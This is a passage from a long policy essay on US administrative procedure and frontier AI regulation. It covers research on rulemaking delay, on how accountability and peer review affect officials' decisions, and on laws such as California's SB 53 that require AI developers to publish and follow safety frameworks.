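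Yackee and Yackee also describe two studies that cast doubt on other parts of the thesis. William Jordan followed 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found only five cases in which the agency recovered none of its original policy. Connor Raso found that five agencies issued about eight significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules. Jordan's sample could not include rules that officials dropped for fear of losing in court, and Raso's count, which used lists on agency websites, would not include a phone call or an unpublished framework.

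Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that most rules are uncontroversial and nobody claims those are slow, but that ossification affects the roughly 100 rules a year with high economic stakes. Pierce also objected that Yackee and Yackee measured time from the proposal, when agencies have already done much of the work. Wendy Wagner and colleagues had found that the EPA spent an average of four years on its rules for toxic air pollution before proposing them, and a year and a half afterwards.

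Pierce is right about how to time rulemaking, but goes too far in applying the EPA's ratio to Interior and suggesting that most of Interior's rules really took six to eight years. A change to hunting rules probably needs much less preparation than a limit on toxic emissions. Pierce also concedes that nobody had systematically measured the time and staff that large contested rules require. Most of the evidence came from studies of one rule or a few.

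GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, including 39 after the proposal, and ranged from 15 months to about 19 years. The average excludes unfinished work, such as a silica standard that staff had begun in 1997.

Officials and outside experts blamed OSHA's slow standard-setting on added procedures, strict court review and changing priorities. They disagreed about whether fear of losing in court shaped the standards. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that several experts thought adverse rulings had led OSHA to try to make its standards immune to legal challenge, while officials said they did not aim for "bulletproof" standards because they expected to be sued anyway. In some cases GAO could not tell why a standard had taken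 so long.

Government-wide estimates of how long large rules take seem to conflict. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers 361 rules from 2005 to 2014 with economic effects of at least $100 million each. The median time from an agency's first official notice to final publication was 401 days, and only 40 rules took more than five years. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, gives an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015.

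The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, criticized Public Citizen for leaving out rules that agencies finished before listing them on their agendas. Cato found 22 such rules, but removing them raised its median only to 440 days. Much of the gap probably comes from comparing a median with an average, since a few rules that take ten years raise an average considerably but hardly move a median.

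| Study | Rules | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal to final rule | Share finished within a year fell from about 90 to 65 percent |
| Wagner and colleagues | 90 EPA rules | Start of work to final rule | 4 years before the proposal, 1.5 after |
| GAO | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Start of work to final rule | Average 93 months, 39 of them after the proposal |
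| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First official notice to publication | Median 401 days |
| Public Citizen | Large rules since the mid-1990s | First official notice to completion | Average 2.4 years |

More recent work has mostly studied ordinary rules. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, whose answers suggested that their agencies issue many rules and do so quickly. This is good evidence that notice and comment does not paralyse government, but weak evidence about how it affects rules that rich companies fight.

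### Which kind of rule a frontier AI rule would be

A rule requiring safety tests before a model's release would probably be one of the few large, contested rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's Spring 2025 Unified Agenda* (2025) counts 243 economically significant items among the 3,816 on agencies' agendas. Frontier developers can afford long lawsuits, the agency would be measuring a new kind of danger, and much of the evidence would come from the companies it wanted to regulate.

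Major rules can still move quickly when they have political support. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and by the end of 2012 agencies had finished 61 major rules under them, according to Cato. The agencies had new statutes, a president who wanted the rules and an approaching election. OSHA finished only four major rules in the ten years Cato studied, and they took an average of a decade. If Congress passed an AI testing law with the president's support, rulemaking might move at a pace closer to that of the 2010 laws than to OSHA's.

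An agency can be slow even without procedural duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security was free to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule without taking comments, but still took 18 months to do so.

### What a delay does to a numeric threshold

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *T* months to take effect, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In March 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent part of that period.

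The table combines those rates with two rulemaking durations: 13 months, close to Cato's median for major rules, and 39 months, OSHA's average from proposal to final standard.

| Length of rulemaking | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 3.6 times | 9.5 times |
| 39 months | 48 times | 860 times |

Suppose the best model can complete a four-hour task, and Commerce proposes extra testing for any model that can complete an eight-hour one, intending to cover only the next generation. If the rule took 13 months, the best model could by then manage more than 14 hours on the slower trend, and that generation would already be on sale. If it took 39 months, the best model could manage about 190 hours, nearly five working weeks, and even small models might have passed the eight-hour threshold.

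These figures are rough. The trend may not hold for three years, and small errors in the doubling time compound. If the measure doubled every eight months instead of seven, it would grow 29-fold in 39 months, not 48-fold. A score out of 100, like the one on the hacking benchmark discussed earlier, cannot keep doubling. Danger also does not rise in proportion to task length.

Faster rulemaking alone would not solve the problem. Even if Commerce could issue the eight-hour threshold overnight, the measure would grow eightfold in the following year on the faster trend. How quickly an agency can revise a threshold therefore matters at least as much as how quickly it can first issue one.

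Duties that contain no number become outdated much more slowly. A duty to test each new model, report the results and explain why release was acceptable would make as much sense for a model 48 times as capable. The agency would still have to update its tests, but an outdated test would not change which developers had to comply.

### Ways to reduce the delay

Congress could write a broad duty and let an agency apply it case by case. OSHA already enforces a duty of this kind, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and used it in 2009 to cite a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker. A similar duty for AI might require developers to take reasonable precautions against severe harm. However, developers would learn what counted as reasonable mainly by watching the agency penalise someone, and it is hard to call a danger recognised before it has appeared.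 Outsiders would also lose the chance to comment, the retreat from public participation that McGarity feared.

OSHA can issue temporary emergency standards for urgent hazards, but at the time of GAO's study, it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence so hard to assemble. Other agencies have used expedited procedures more freely. In a later review, GAO counted 55 rules that agencies had expedited in response to Covid-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of them.

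Deadlines have a better record at OSHA. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. But Congress had excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, and may set deadlines mainly where the need is clearest. Agencies also miss deadlines. Pierce cites a 1985 study that found the EPA had met only 17 percent of 328 Clean Air Act deadlines. At the seven-month rate, even 55 months allows nearly eight doublings.

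If a threshold expired after 18 months, Commerce would have to review it to keep it, so an old threshold couldn't survive through neglect. But a renewal that took 13 months would have to start five months after the threshold took effect, and opponents could end the rule by delaying the renewal. Congress could avoid this by letting only the number expire and keeping the duty to test. The Clean Air Act similarly requires the EPA to review certain pollution standards regularly, and EPA officials told GAO that this requirement had helped them.

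Frequent change also has a drawback. Nielson, in *Optimal Ossification*, argues that delay can be valuable. In related work, Nielson points out that companies may invest more readily in complying with a rule that officials cannot easily withdraw. A developer might hesitate to build an expensive testing laboratory to meet a requirement due to lapse next year. Bagley thinks such cases are rare.

Agencies can also adopt technical standards written by outside bodies. Congress let OSHA do this without public comment in its first two years, and OSHA's rules still draw on about 200 of these standards. The vast majority have not changed since, despite decades of new machinery. Adopting a standard is quick, but federal publishing rules let an agency incorporate only a particular edition, so it has to act again to adopt each update. An AI standards body could keep its tests current while the law still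 required the old ones. Developers would also probably supply many of the body's experts.

Courts could require less of agencies. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned railway of about 88 miles to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had produced an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the approval, partly because the study contained too little about extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope of such a study. Justice Kavanaugh described the environmental statute as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and added that a flaw in a study does not by itself justify cancelling a project.

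*Seven County* helps an agency that has already done a great deal of work and faces a demand for more. But the ruling interprets the National Environmental Policy Act and does not remove the duty to answer significant comments on a rule. A year earlier, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Court had suspended a pollution plan because the agency had answered one objection poorly. An AI agency could cite *Seven County* against a complaint that its study of a testing rule should have covered every indirect effect on the economy, but the case would be a weak answer to evidence that the test did not work.

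Congress could go further and bar courts from reviewing AI rules altogether, as some writers on ossification have proposed for rulemaking in general. Export control law already comes close to this, as Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. A more limited change, which Bagley thinks is worth considering, would stop companies from challenging a rule until the agency enforces it against them. The rule could then take effect sooner, but developers would have to comply or risk a penalty to find out whether it was lawful.

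Agencies can save time without any change in the law. Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, studied economically significant rules that agencies proposed from 2007 to 2010. Adding one more type of specialist, such as a lawyer or an economist, to the core team was associated with a fall of more than 30 percent in the time an agency took to finish a rule. But rules finished one standard deviation faster were over 7 percentage points more likely to lose at least partly in court. This association doesn't prove that haste caused the losses, but it fits the view that some of the time goes into work that judges value.

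AI tools could help agencies process public comments faster. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made this way. Sorting by sentiment also does little to identify the significant objections that an agency must answer.

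Even a perfect tool for handling comments would leave most of the delay in place, because comments come after the proposal. The EPA rules that Wagner and colleagues studied took an average of five and a half years, four of them before the proposal. AI might save more time in that earlier stage, by helping staff to analyse studies and estimate costs. But companies could use the same tools to file longer and more technical objections, each of which the agency would have to read.

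## Does procedure improve decisions?

A slower decision about a frontier model may be worth the wait if it is better. "Better" can mean that officials get the facts right, for example by correctly judging that a model can break into a hospital's network. It can also mean that they treat similar models alike, that the decision survives in court, or that people who dislike it still comply. Decisions can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, officials who blocked every new model would treat similar models alike but would often be wrong.

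The effect of procedure is hard to measure because agencies choose how much of it to use. They write longer explanations for the rules most likely to end in a lawsuit, so a simple comparison might show that heavily explained rules lose in court more often, even if the explanations helped. Researchers can avoid this problem if cases get the extra step at random, but agencies rarely allow that.

Accuracy is also hard to judge. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers point out that a sound warning can look mistaken because leaders acted on it. Similarly, if Commerce keeps a dangerous model off the market, nobody sees the attacks the model would have made possible.

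### Having to explain a decision

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to somebody else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under certain conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their view.

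Accountability can fail to improve decisions or make them worse. People who know their audience's opinion tend to drift towards it. People who have already committed to a decision put their effort into showing that they were right, which Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, calls "post-decisional bolstering". In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

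Administrative law meets some of these conditions. Officials writing a rule know from the start that a court may read their explanation, and they usually cannot predict which judges will hear the case. But they also answer to a president whose views they know, and officials who expect the White House to want a model restricted or released are more likely to conform to that view.

A later review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019), covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. It lists many benefits of accountability for individual decisions but cautions that the findings do not always transfer to government. About 83 percent of the research took place in laboratories and 73 percent used students, on whom accountability has larger effects than on professionals.

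*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) describes an attempt in the Netherlands to close that gap. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half suggesting mismanagement and half suggesting innocence. They had limited time and could not take notes. They then estimated how likely mismanagement was and explained their view.

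The first version, with 86 students and 77 professional regulators, could not test accountability because many participants overlooked the sentence telling them that someone would assess their judgments. For a further group of 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers made the warning harder to miss by announcing a face-to-face discussion with peers and professors. Participants who expected that discussion recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors, but they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other rather than just list points.

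This is the experiment closest to the situation of an official reading a file of mixed evidence about a risky model. But it used a single small sample, and a weaker version of the same idea had already shown no effect. That earlier result suggests that a duty to explain does little to improve decisions when officials do not expect anyone to enforce it. Commerce officials using export controls are in roughly that position, because a court will seldom examine their reasons.

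Other researchers have found no benefit. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, asked 144 people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to justify 20 of its 250 estimates well enough for a stranger to reproduce them. Its estimates were no more accurate than the others', and the data favored no effect over a difference between the groups by a factor of five to six. A further experiment with 110 people and an easier formula had the same result. Justifying a judgment only made people less confident in it.

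The two results are compatible. In the bug task, people saw the correct answer after every attempt in training, so they learned from the feedback and had little to gain from explaining themselves. In the Dutch task, people received no feedback and plenty of conflicting evidence, and expecting questions seems to have made them read more carefully. A decision about a frontier model looks more like the Dutch task.

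### Reasons written before a decision and after it

An agency can write its explanation while it is still deciding, or have its lawyers write one afterward. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, tested the effect of this timing in three experiments with serving judges in China. Some of the judges received information designed to make them dislike the defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than those who decided immediately.

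Making judges wait and think before they decided had a similar effect, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the pause rather than the written reasons. When judges had someone else write their reasons, as they often do with clerks, their biases became stronger. The experiments covered one kind of bias in one country's courts, and the judges knew their decisions would not affect real defendants.

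Written reasons can also hide a bias. Liu and Li's *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019), another study of serving Chinese judges, found that judges swayed by irrelevant facts could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result, so a reader of the opinion alone might not notice the bias. This is the problem that pretext doctrine tries to address, and it is why Judge Lin learned more from the dates of the Pentagon's documents than she could have from the memo's text.

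Michael wrote the Pentagon's analysis of Claude after Hegseth had announced the exclusion, so one official was supplying reasons for a decision another had already made. Liu's evidence suggests that this arrangement is the least likely to correct a mistake. The research also counts against the D.C. Circuit's view that late notice did not harm Anthropic, because Tetlock would expect an official who has publicly committed to a decision to defend it rather than reconsider it.

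AI may make this pattern more common. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models*, describe a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a language model writes the reasoning for it, and the judges revise the text. They expect this practice to last. An agency working this way could produce a longer and better explanation than Michael's with almost no effort, without anyone thinking harder before deciding.

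### Judging officials by results

Administrative law mostly judges people on how they reached a decision (process accountability) rather than on whether they turned out to be right (outcome accountability). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test or a case of Ebola in the European Union.

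The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to three groups. They told one group that only accuracy counted, another that only the quality of their reasoning counted, and the third that both counted equally. All three groups received the same training. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for certainty in the wrong answer. A forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance to something that happens scores 0.125.

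| What forecasters answered for | Average score of the group's combined forecasts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.330 |
| Reasoning and accuracy | 0.297 |
| Accuracy only | 0.277 |

The advantage of accuracy accountability over process accountability grew over the year. People who were accountable for nothing scored 0.411, which suggests that even process accountability was better than none. This comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited those people separately and did not train them, although training made little difference elsewhere in the study.

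One clear advantage of judging volunteers on their reasoning was that their explanations helped other forecasters improve their estimates. An agency's published reasons could similarly help a later official, or a different agency, judge the next model, even if writing them did little to improve the first decision.

The study suggests that procedure can reward activity rather than accuracy. Half of each volunteer's reasoning score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system, so a different reasoning score might have done better. But agencies also have an incentive to produce what their judges can count, and a 10,000-page record shows effort but may contain no good estimate of what a model can do.

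Outcome accountability has its own fault, which Tetlock and Mellers illustrate with nuclear proliferation. Analysts who will be punished for missing a secret weapons programme start seeing such programmes in too many countries. They become more cautious but no better at telling which countries have one.

Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. One reviewer stops 9 of them and 40 of the 90 harmless models. Another stops 6 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones. By the standard statistical measure, both are about equally good at telling dangerous models from harmless ones, and they differ only in how much evidence they require before stopping a release. Punishing officials after a disaster would make reviewers like the second act like the first. Better tests or more careful reading of the results would let reviewers stop more dangerous models without stopping more harmless ones.

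### Review by colleagues

Agencies can also have someone else check a decision before it takes effect. The best evidence comes from restaurant inspections in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns leading inspections, and each scored violations independently.

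In a trial of peer review, inspectors often cited the same condition differently. One said that comparing scores had been a "wake-up call", according to Notice & Comment. Peer review led inspectors to cite more violations. Stanford Lawyer reports that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the staff became more consistent. Bagley, the critic of procedure, called the trial "rare and exciting stuff" in Notice & Comment.

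The trial shows that a cheap procedure can change what officials do in their ordinary work. It does not establish that diners became safer, because citing more violations is only a step towards that. Ho and Becky Elias, then the manager of the county's food programme, led the project and also wrote *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019) about its success, but random assignment limits how much their enthusiasm could have affected the result.

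An earlier change in the same county was less successful. According to a Cato Institute brief, the health department put about half of the violations in its code on a checklist in 2005. Ho and two colleagues compared the listed and unlisted violations over time and found that the checklist had no appreciable effect on how inspectors worked. The checklist reminded inspectors of rules they thought they already knew, whereas a fellow inspector could show them that they had been reading those rules differently.

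Outside experts are harder to use. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) describes a randomised trial at the US Patent and Trademark Office that took three years and recruited 336 prominent scientists to comment on patent applications. Examiners who received the comments searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant the patent on first review. But the effects were weaker, and the costs much higher, than advocates of peer review had predicted. Experts on AI security are scarcer than experts in most patent fields, and many work for the companies whose models the government would be reviewing.

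The largest study, *Quality review of mass adjudication* by Ho and colleagues, found that review did not work. From 2003 to 2016 the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over disability benefits, randomly picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions. Staff attorneys checked them and wrote to the judge about any legal error, so that the judge could correct it before the decision went out. In data on nearly 600,000 cases, the checks made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often a court overturned the decision.

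The researchers blamed the programme's design. The Board also used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate, which it reported as a measure of its performance, so an attorney who marked more errors lowered the rate. The Board therefore reported that well over 90 percent of its decisions were accurate, while the court that hears veterans' appeals was sending back most of the decisions that reached it. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, quotes the researchers as finding a "sobering picture" of agencies' ability to build such checks for themselves. In 2023 GAO found that the Board still had not fully assessed why its judges made the same common errors.

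The difference between these results seems to be explained better by the design of the reviews than by their thoroughness. In King County, two inspectors visited the same kitchen and each had to give an opinion without seeing the other's. At the Board, a lawyer read a finished draft and had a reason to pass it. Government testers who checked each other's conclusions about a model, in an agency that advertised how rarely it made mistakes, would be in much the same position as the Board's lawyers.

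### Courts and public comments

Nobody has randomly assigned federal rules to judicial review or public comment, so the evidence on both is observational. In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott traced what happened after federal appeals courts sent decisions back to agencies. In about 40 percent of those cases, the challenger eventually got a major change in the agency's position. This suggests that sending a decision back often changes its substance as well as its stated reasons. It does not show that the new positions were wiser, because some agencies may have given in to avoid another lawsuit.

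How strictly courts review agencies may matter less than lawyers assume. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court abandoned this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in 2024. Stiglitz (2026) compared how agencies fared in court under different rules of deference and found no consistent link between the rules and agencies' success. For instance, their success did not change substantially when the *Chevron* period began.

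One explanation is that judges decide cases in much the same way whatever the doctrine. Another is that agencies take more legal risks when they expect judges to be lenient and fewer when they don't, so their success rate hardly changes. If the second explanation is right, review influences decisions before anyone sues, an effect that win rates don't measure. For an AI agency, whether courts review its decisions would then matter more than the precise test they apply.

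Some forms of consultation before a rule is proposed seem useful. *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Jerry Ellig and Rosemarie Fike, 2016) uses expert scores for the economic analyses that accompany the most expensive federal rules. Analyses tended to score higher when the agency had published an early notice of its plans or consulted regulated companies and advisory committees, and lower when it had held public meetings with interested groups before the proposal.

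A likely reason is that agencies use notices to request information, whereas a meeting is a good place to state a position. But agencies choose when to hold meetings, and may hold them for rules that are already in political trouble. The scores also rate the economic analysis, which can be good even when the rule is bad, and they came from the Mercatus Center, a research institute generally sceptical of regulation.

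Comments can change rules, though some commenters have more influence than others. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared about 30 rules with the roughly 1,700 comments agencies received on them. Agencies tended to change final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, and did not appear to do so for other interest groups. The study did not assess whose arguments were right, so agencies may have followed businesses because they sent better evidence.

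*Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), the study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters that timed the EPA's toxic air pollution rules, also found that industry sent about four-fifths of the comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The imbalance was greater before the EPA proposed a rule, when companies had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did.

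These figures suggest that public comment adds information mainly from people who can afford to supply it. Participation in a rulemaking on frontier models could be even more one-sided than in the EPA's, since outside groups can at least measure the air near a factory. The imbalance before rules were proposed is also relevant to the White House's unpublished framework for frontier models, which resembles the EPA's informal stage without the public stage that followed.

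### Whether reasons win acceptance

Stiglitz argues in *The Reasoning State* (2022) that the main benefit of reason-giving is trust. On this theory, Congress hands decisions to agencies partly because courts force agencies to give public reasons, which helps citizens believe that the agencies are not acting for private ends. If that is right, a duty to explain could be worthwhile even where it never changes a decision.

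Experiments with hypothetical laws support a weaker claim. *Giving Reasons as a Means to Enhance Compliance with Legal Norms* found that people were more willing to comply with a rule when given good reasons for it, and that questionable reasons might make them less willing. But a notice giving good reasons might not have satisfied the security specialists who criticised Commerce's unexplained June order against Anthropic, because they objected mainly to the decision itself.

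The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which advertising professionals took part in a staged meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to stress whatever their own colleagues would find acceptable, and did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information. A policy official who reports to a trade negotiator and a tester who reports to an intelligence agency might therefore explain the same model differently.

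### What carries over to a frontier model

Restaurant inspectors apply the same code hundreds of times and can compare notes on the same kitchen, but a decision to restrict a frontier model may happen once, in a few days, on partly secret evidence. Consistency in that sense means little when the government has made only a few such decisions. The tournament forecasters learned from regular feedback, with about three questions resolving each month, while an official who delays a model may never learn whether the delay was necessary.

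Some findings depend less on repetition. Liu's judges did better on a single decision when they wrote reasons or paused first, and the Dutch professionals read a single mixed file more carefully when they expected questions. Both steps can be done in a day, and they would also work on classified evidence, since the reasons and the questioner can be secret too. An independent second opinion would also transfer, provided that the second team sees the raw test results and reports before it learns the first team's view.

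The case for late explanations is much weaker. An official who acts at once and sends the company the reasons three weeks later gains none of the benefit that Liu found. The explanation still lets a court or the company discover a mistake, as happened when the Pentagon dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off. But this outside scrutiny requires someone with both the file and the power to act on it.

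The research doesn't show how people behave when evidence is kept from the party best able to correct it, because everyone in the experiments worked from the same material. When the government restricts a model, the developer may have the test results and the government may have the intelligence, and each may have good reasons not to share. Giving the developer a short, partial account of the concern and a day to answer seems sensible, and the Amazon finding about Fable 5 could have been shared in that time. But the case for doing so rests on common sense and one court file, not on experiments.

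There is no good evidence that public comment would improve an urgent decision about one model. The studies of public comment looked at general rules that agencies developed over years. They found that comments influenced the rules, which does not show that comments made the rules more accurate.

### How to test it directly

Researchers could test procedures on deployment decisions without putting the public at risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could assemble files on models that companies have already released, each containing only what testers knew the week before release, with the names removed. Teams of officials and evaluators would then choose whether to allow the release, delay it or limit it to vetted users. Chance would decide which procedure each team followed:

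- decide first and write a justification afterwards;
- write the reasons first and then decide;
- write provisional reasons, read the developer's reply, and then decide.

Each team would also forecast events that researchers could check, such as whether outsiders would get past the reviewed model's safeguards within 30 days, or whether a model that anyone can download would match the reviewed model's hacking score within six months. Researchers would measure the accuracy of these forecasts with Brier scores, and measure consistency by giving every file to two teams under each procedure. Administrative lawyers who did not know which procedure a team had used could judge whether its explanation would hold up in court, and developers and security specialists could say whether they would accept it.

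Live decisions alone would accumulate too slowly to show whether one procedure works better than another. Suppose teams make the right call 60 percent of the time under one procedure and 75 percent under another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 150 independent decisions under each procedure, or 300 in all. If the government reviewed 40 models a year, that would take seven and a half years, and the last models would differ greatly from the first. Researchers can get many decisions at once from old files, and can learn more from each file by collecting several forecasts on it.

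In a test on old files, reviewers might recognise a famous model and remember what happened to it, so the files should mostly cover obscure ones. No test can reproduce political pressure such as a telephone call from the White House, and that pressure may be what procedure most needs to withstand.

A small live trial could address part of that. The government could randomly select some of the models it reviews for an independent assessment by a second team, much as the Board of Veterans' Appeals chose drafts at random. Congress would have to assign the scoring to a body outside the agency, so that scorers would not make their employer look bad by finding errors.

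## Applying the same duties to AI companies

A trial inside a government agency could improve only the government's own decisions. Companies make most decisions to release frontier models, and the APA's procedural duties do not apply to them. Some legislatures have imposed partial equivalents, and some companies have adopted their own.

### Why a company is not an agency

Neither public money nor heavy regulation turns a private company into an agency. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors had run a diabetes study with millions of dollars in federal grants. The Supreme Court held that they were not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, because the government did not supervise their work day to day.

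Constitutional duties, such as giving people notice and a hearing, also bind only the government. Under the state action doctrine, courts treat a private body as the government in a few situations. *Manhattan Community Access v. Halleck* (2019) listed the main ones: the body performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, the government compels the particular act, or the two act together. Running an election meets the first test, but operating a public access television channel does not. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that even an electricity company with a state-granted monopoly was not a state actor when it cut off a customer without a hearing. Releasing an AI model is even further from a traditional government function than supplying electricity.

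Compulsion is the more realistic argument. If officials ordered a developer to refuse a customer, the customer could argue that the government had made the decision. The government would then be responsible for it, but would owe constitutional duties, not notice and comment. The Court's present majority has given no sign of wanting a broader state-action doctrine, and it stressed in *Halleck* that the doctrine's limits protect private freedom.

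The private delegation doctrine limits the government's ability to hand its own power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission decided. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. A developer that releases its own model uses no delegated government power, so the doctrine does not apply. It would matter if Congress let an industry body decide which models other developers could release.

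### The case for borrowing public duties

Much of the scholarship grew out of government contracting. In *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003), Jody Freeman argued that a government hiring a company to run a prison or a welfare programme can demand fairness, openness and rational decisions, so that contracting out could spread public duties instead of evading them. In *Privatization as Delegation* (2003), Gillian Metzger thought courts should ask whether the government has given a private body power over other people. If it has, the government should have to provide a way to hold that body accountable. In a 2002 article in the *UCLA Law Review*, Jack Beermann considered "administrative-law-like obligations" for private organisations more generally.

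Freeman's method works when the government is paying, as with the GSA's contract clause. Metzger's method might apply when a developer and federal officials jointly choose which companies get early access to a model. Neither method makes an ordinary product release a public act.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take a more modest approach. Following English administrative law, they treat a decision as a long process and ask organisations to keep records at each stage so that someone can review it later. They expressly do not argue that public-sector standards should bind companies. An agency's duty to compile a record prevents one obstacle they identify, "unwitting opacity", in which nobody conceals anything but nobody thought to write down why the organisation built or used the system as it did.

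The first of four main objections to going further is free speech. The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak, and courts most readily accept duties to disclose plain facts about a product. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report to the state on how their services might harm children, partly because it made them give opinions on a contested subject. A duty to publish test results would be easier to defend than a duty to explain why a model's risks are acceptable, although the explanation matters most in administrative law.

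Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, because companies can redact a public version and give regulators the full one. Competition is a harder problem. A company that delays a release while it answers objections may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait, and rivals that agree to wait may break antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

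The most fundamental objection is that a company has no public mandate. A court can call an agency's decision arbitrary because Congress has told the agency what to consider. Nobody has told a developer what to consider, and it may lawfully release a model because it wants the revenue. Recent laws avoid this problem by requiring the company to write its own standard and then holding it to that standard.

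### Laws that make developers explain themselves

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the leading American example. Its background is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach that lets companies use their expertise but makes them publish enough for others to check. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the Act as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable ones.

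California's *SB 53* covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework setting out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and they must then follow it. Agencies have long had a similar duty. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the attorney general had to follow his own regulations when a man facing deportation asked to stay.

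If a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes in *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* that some information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

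New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, a code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still meet those duties and show compliance some other way.

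| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
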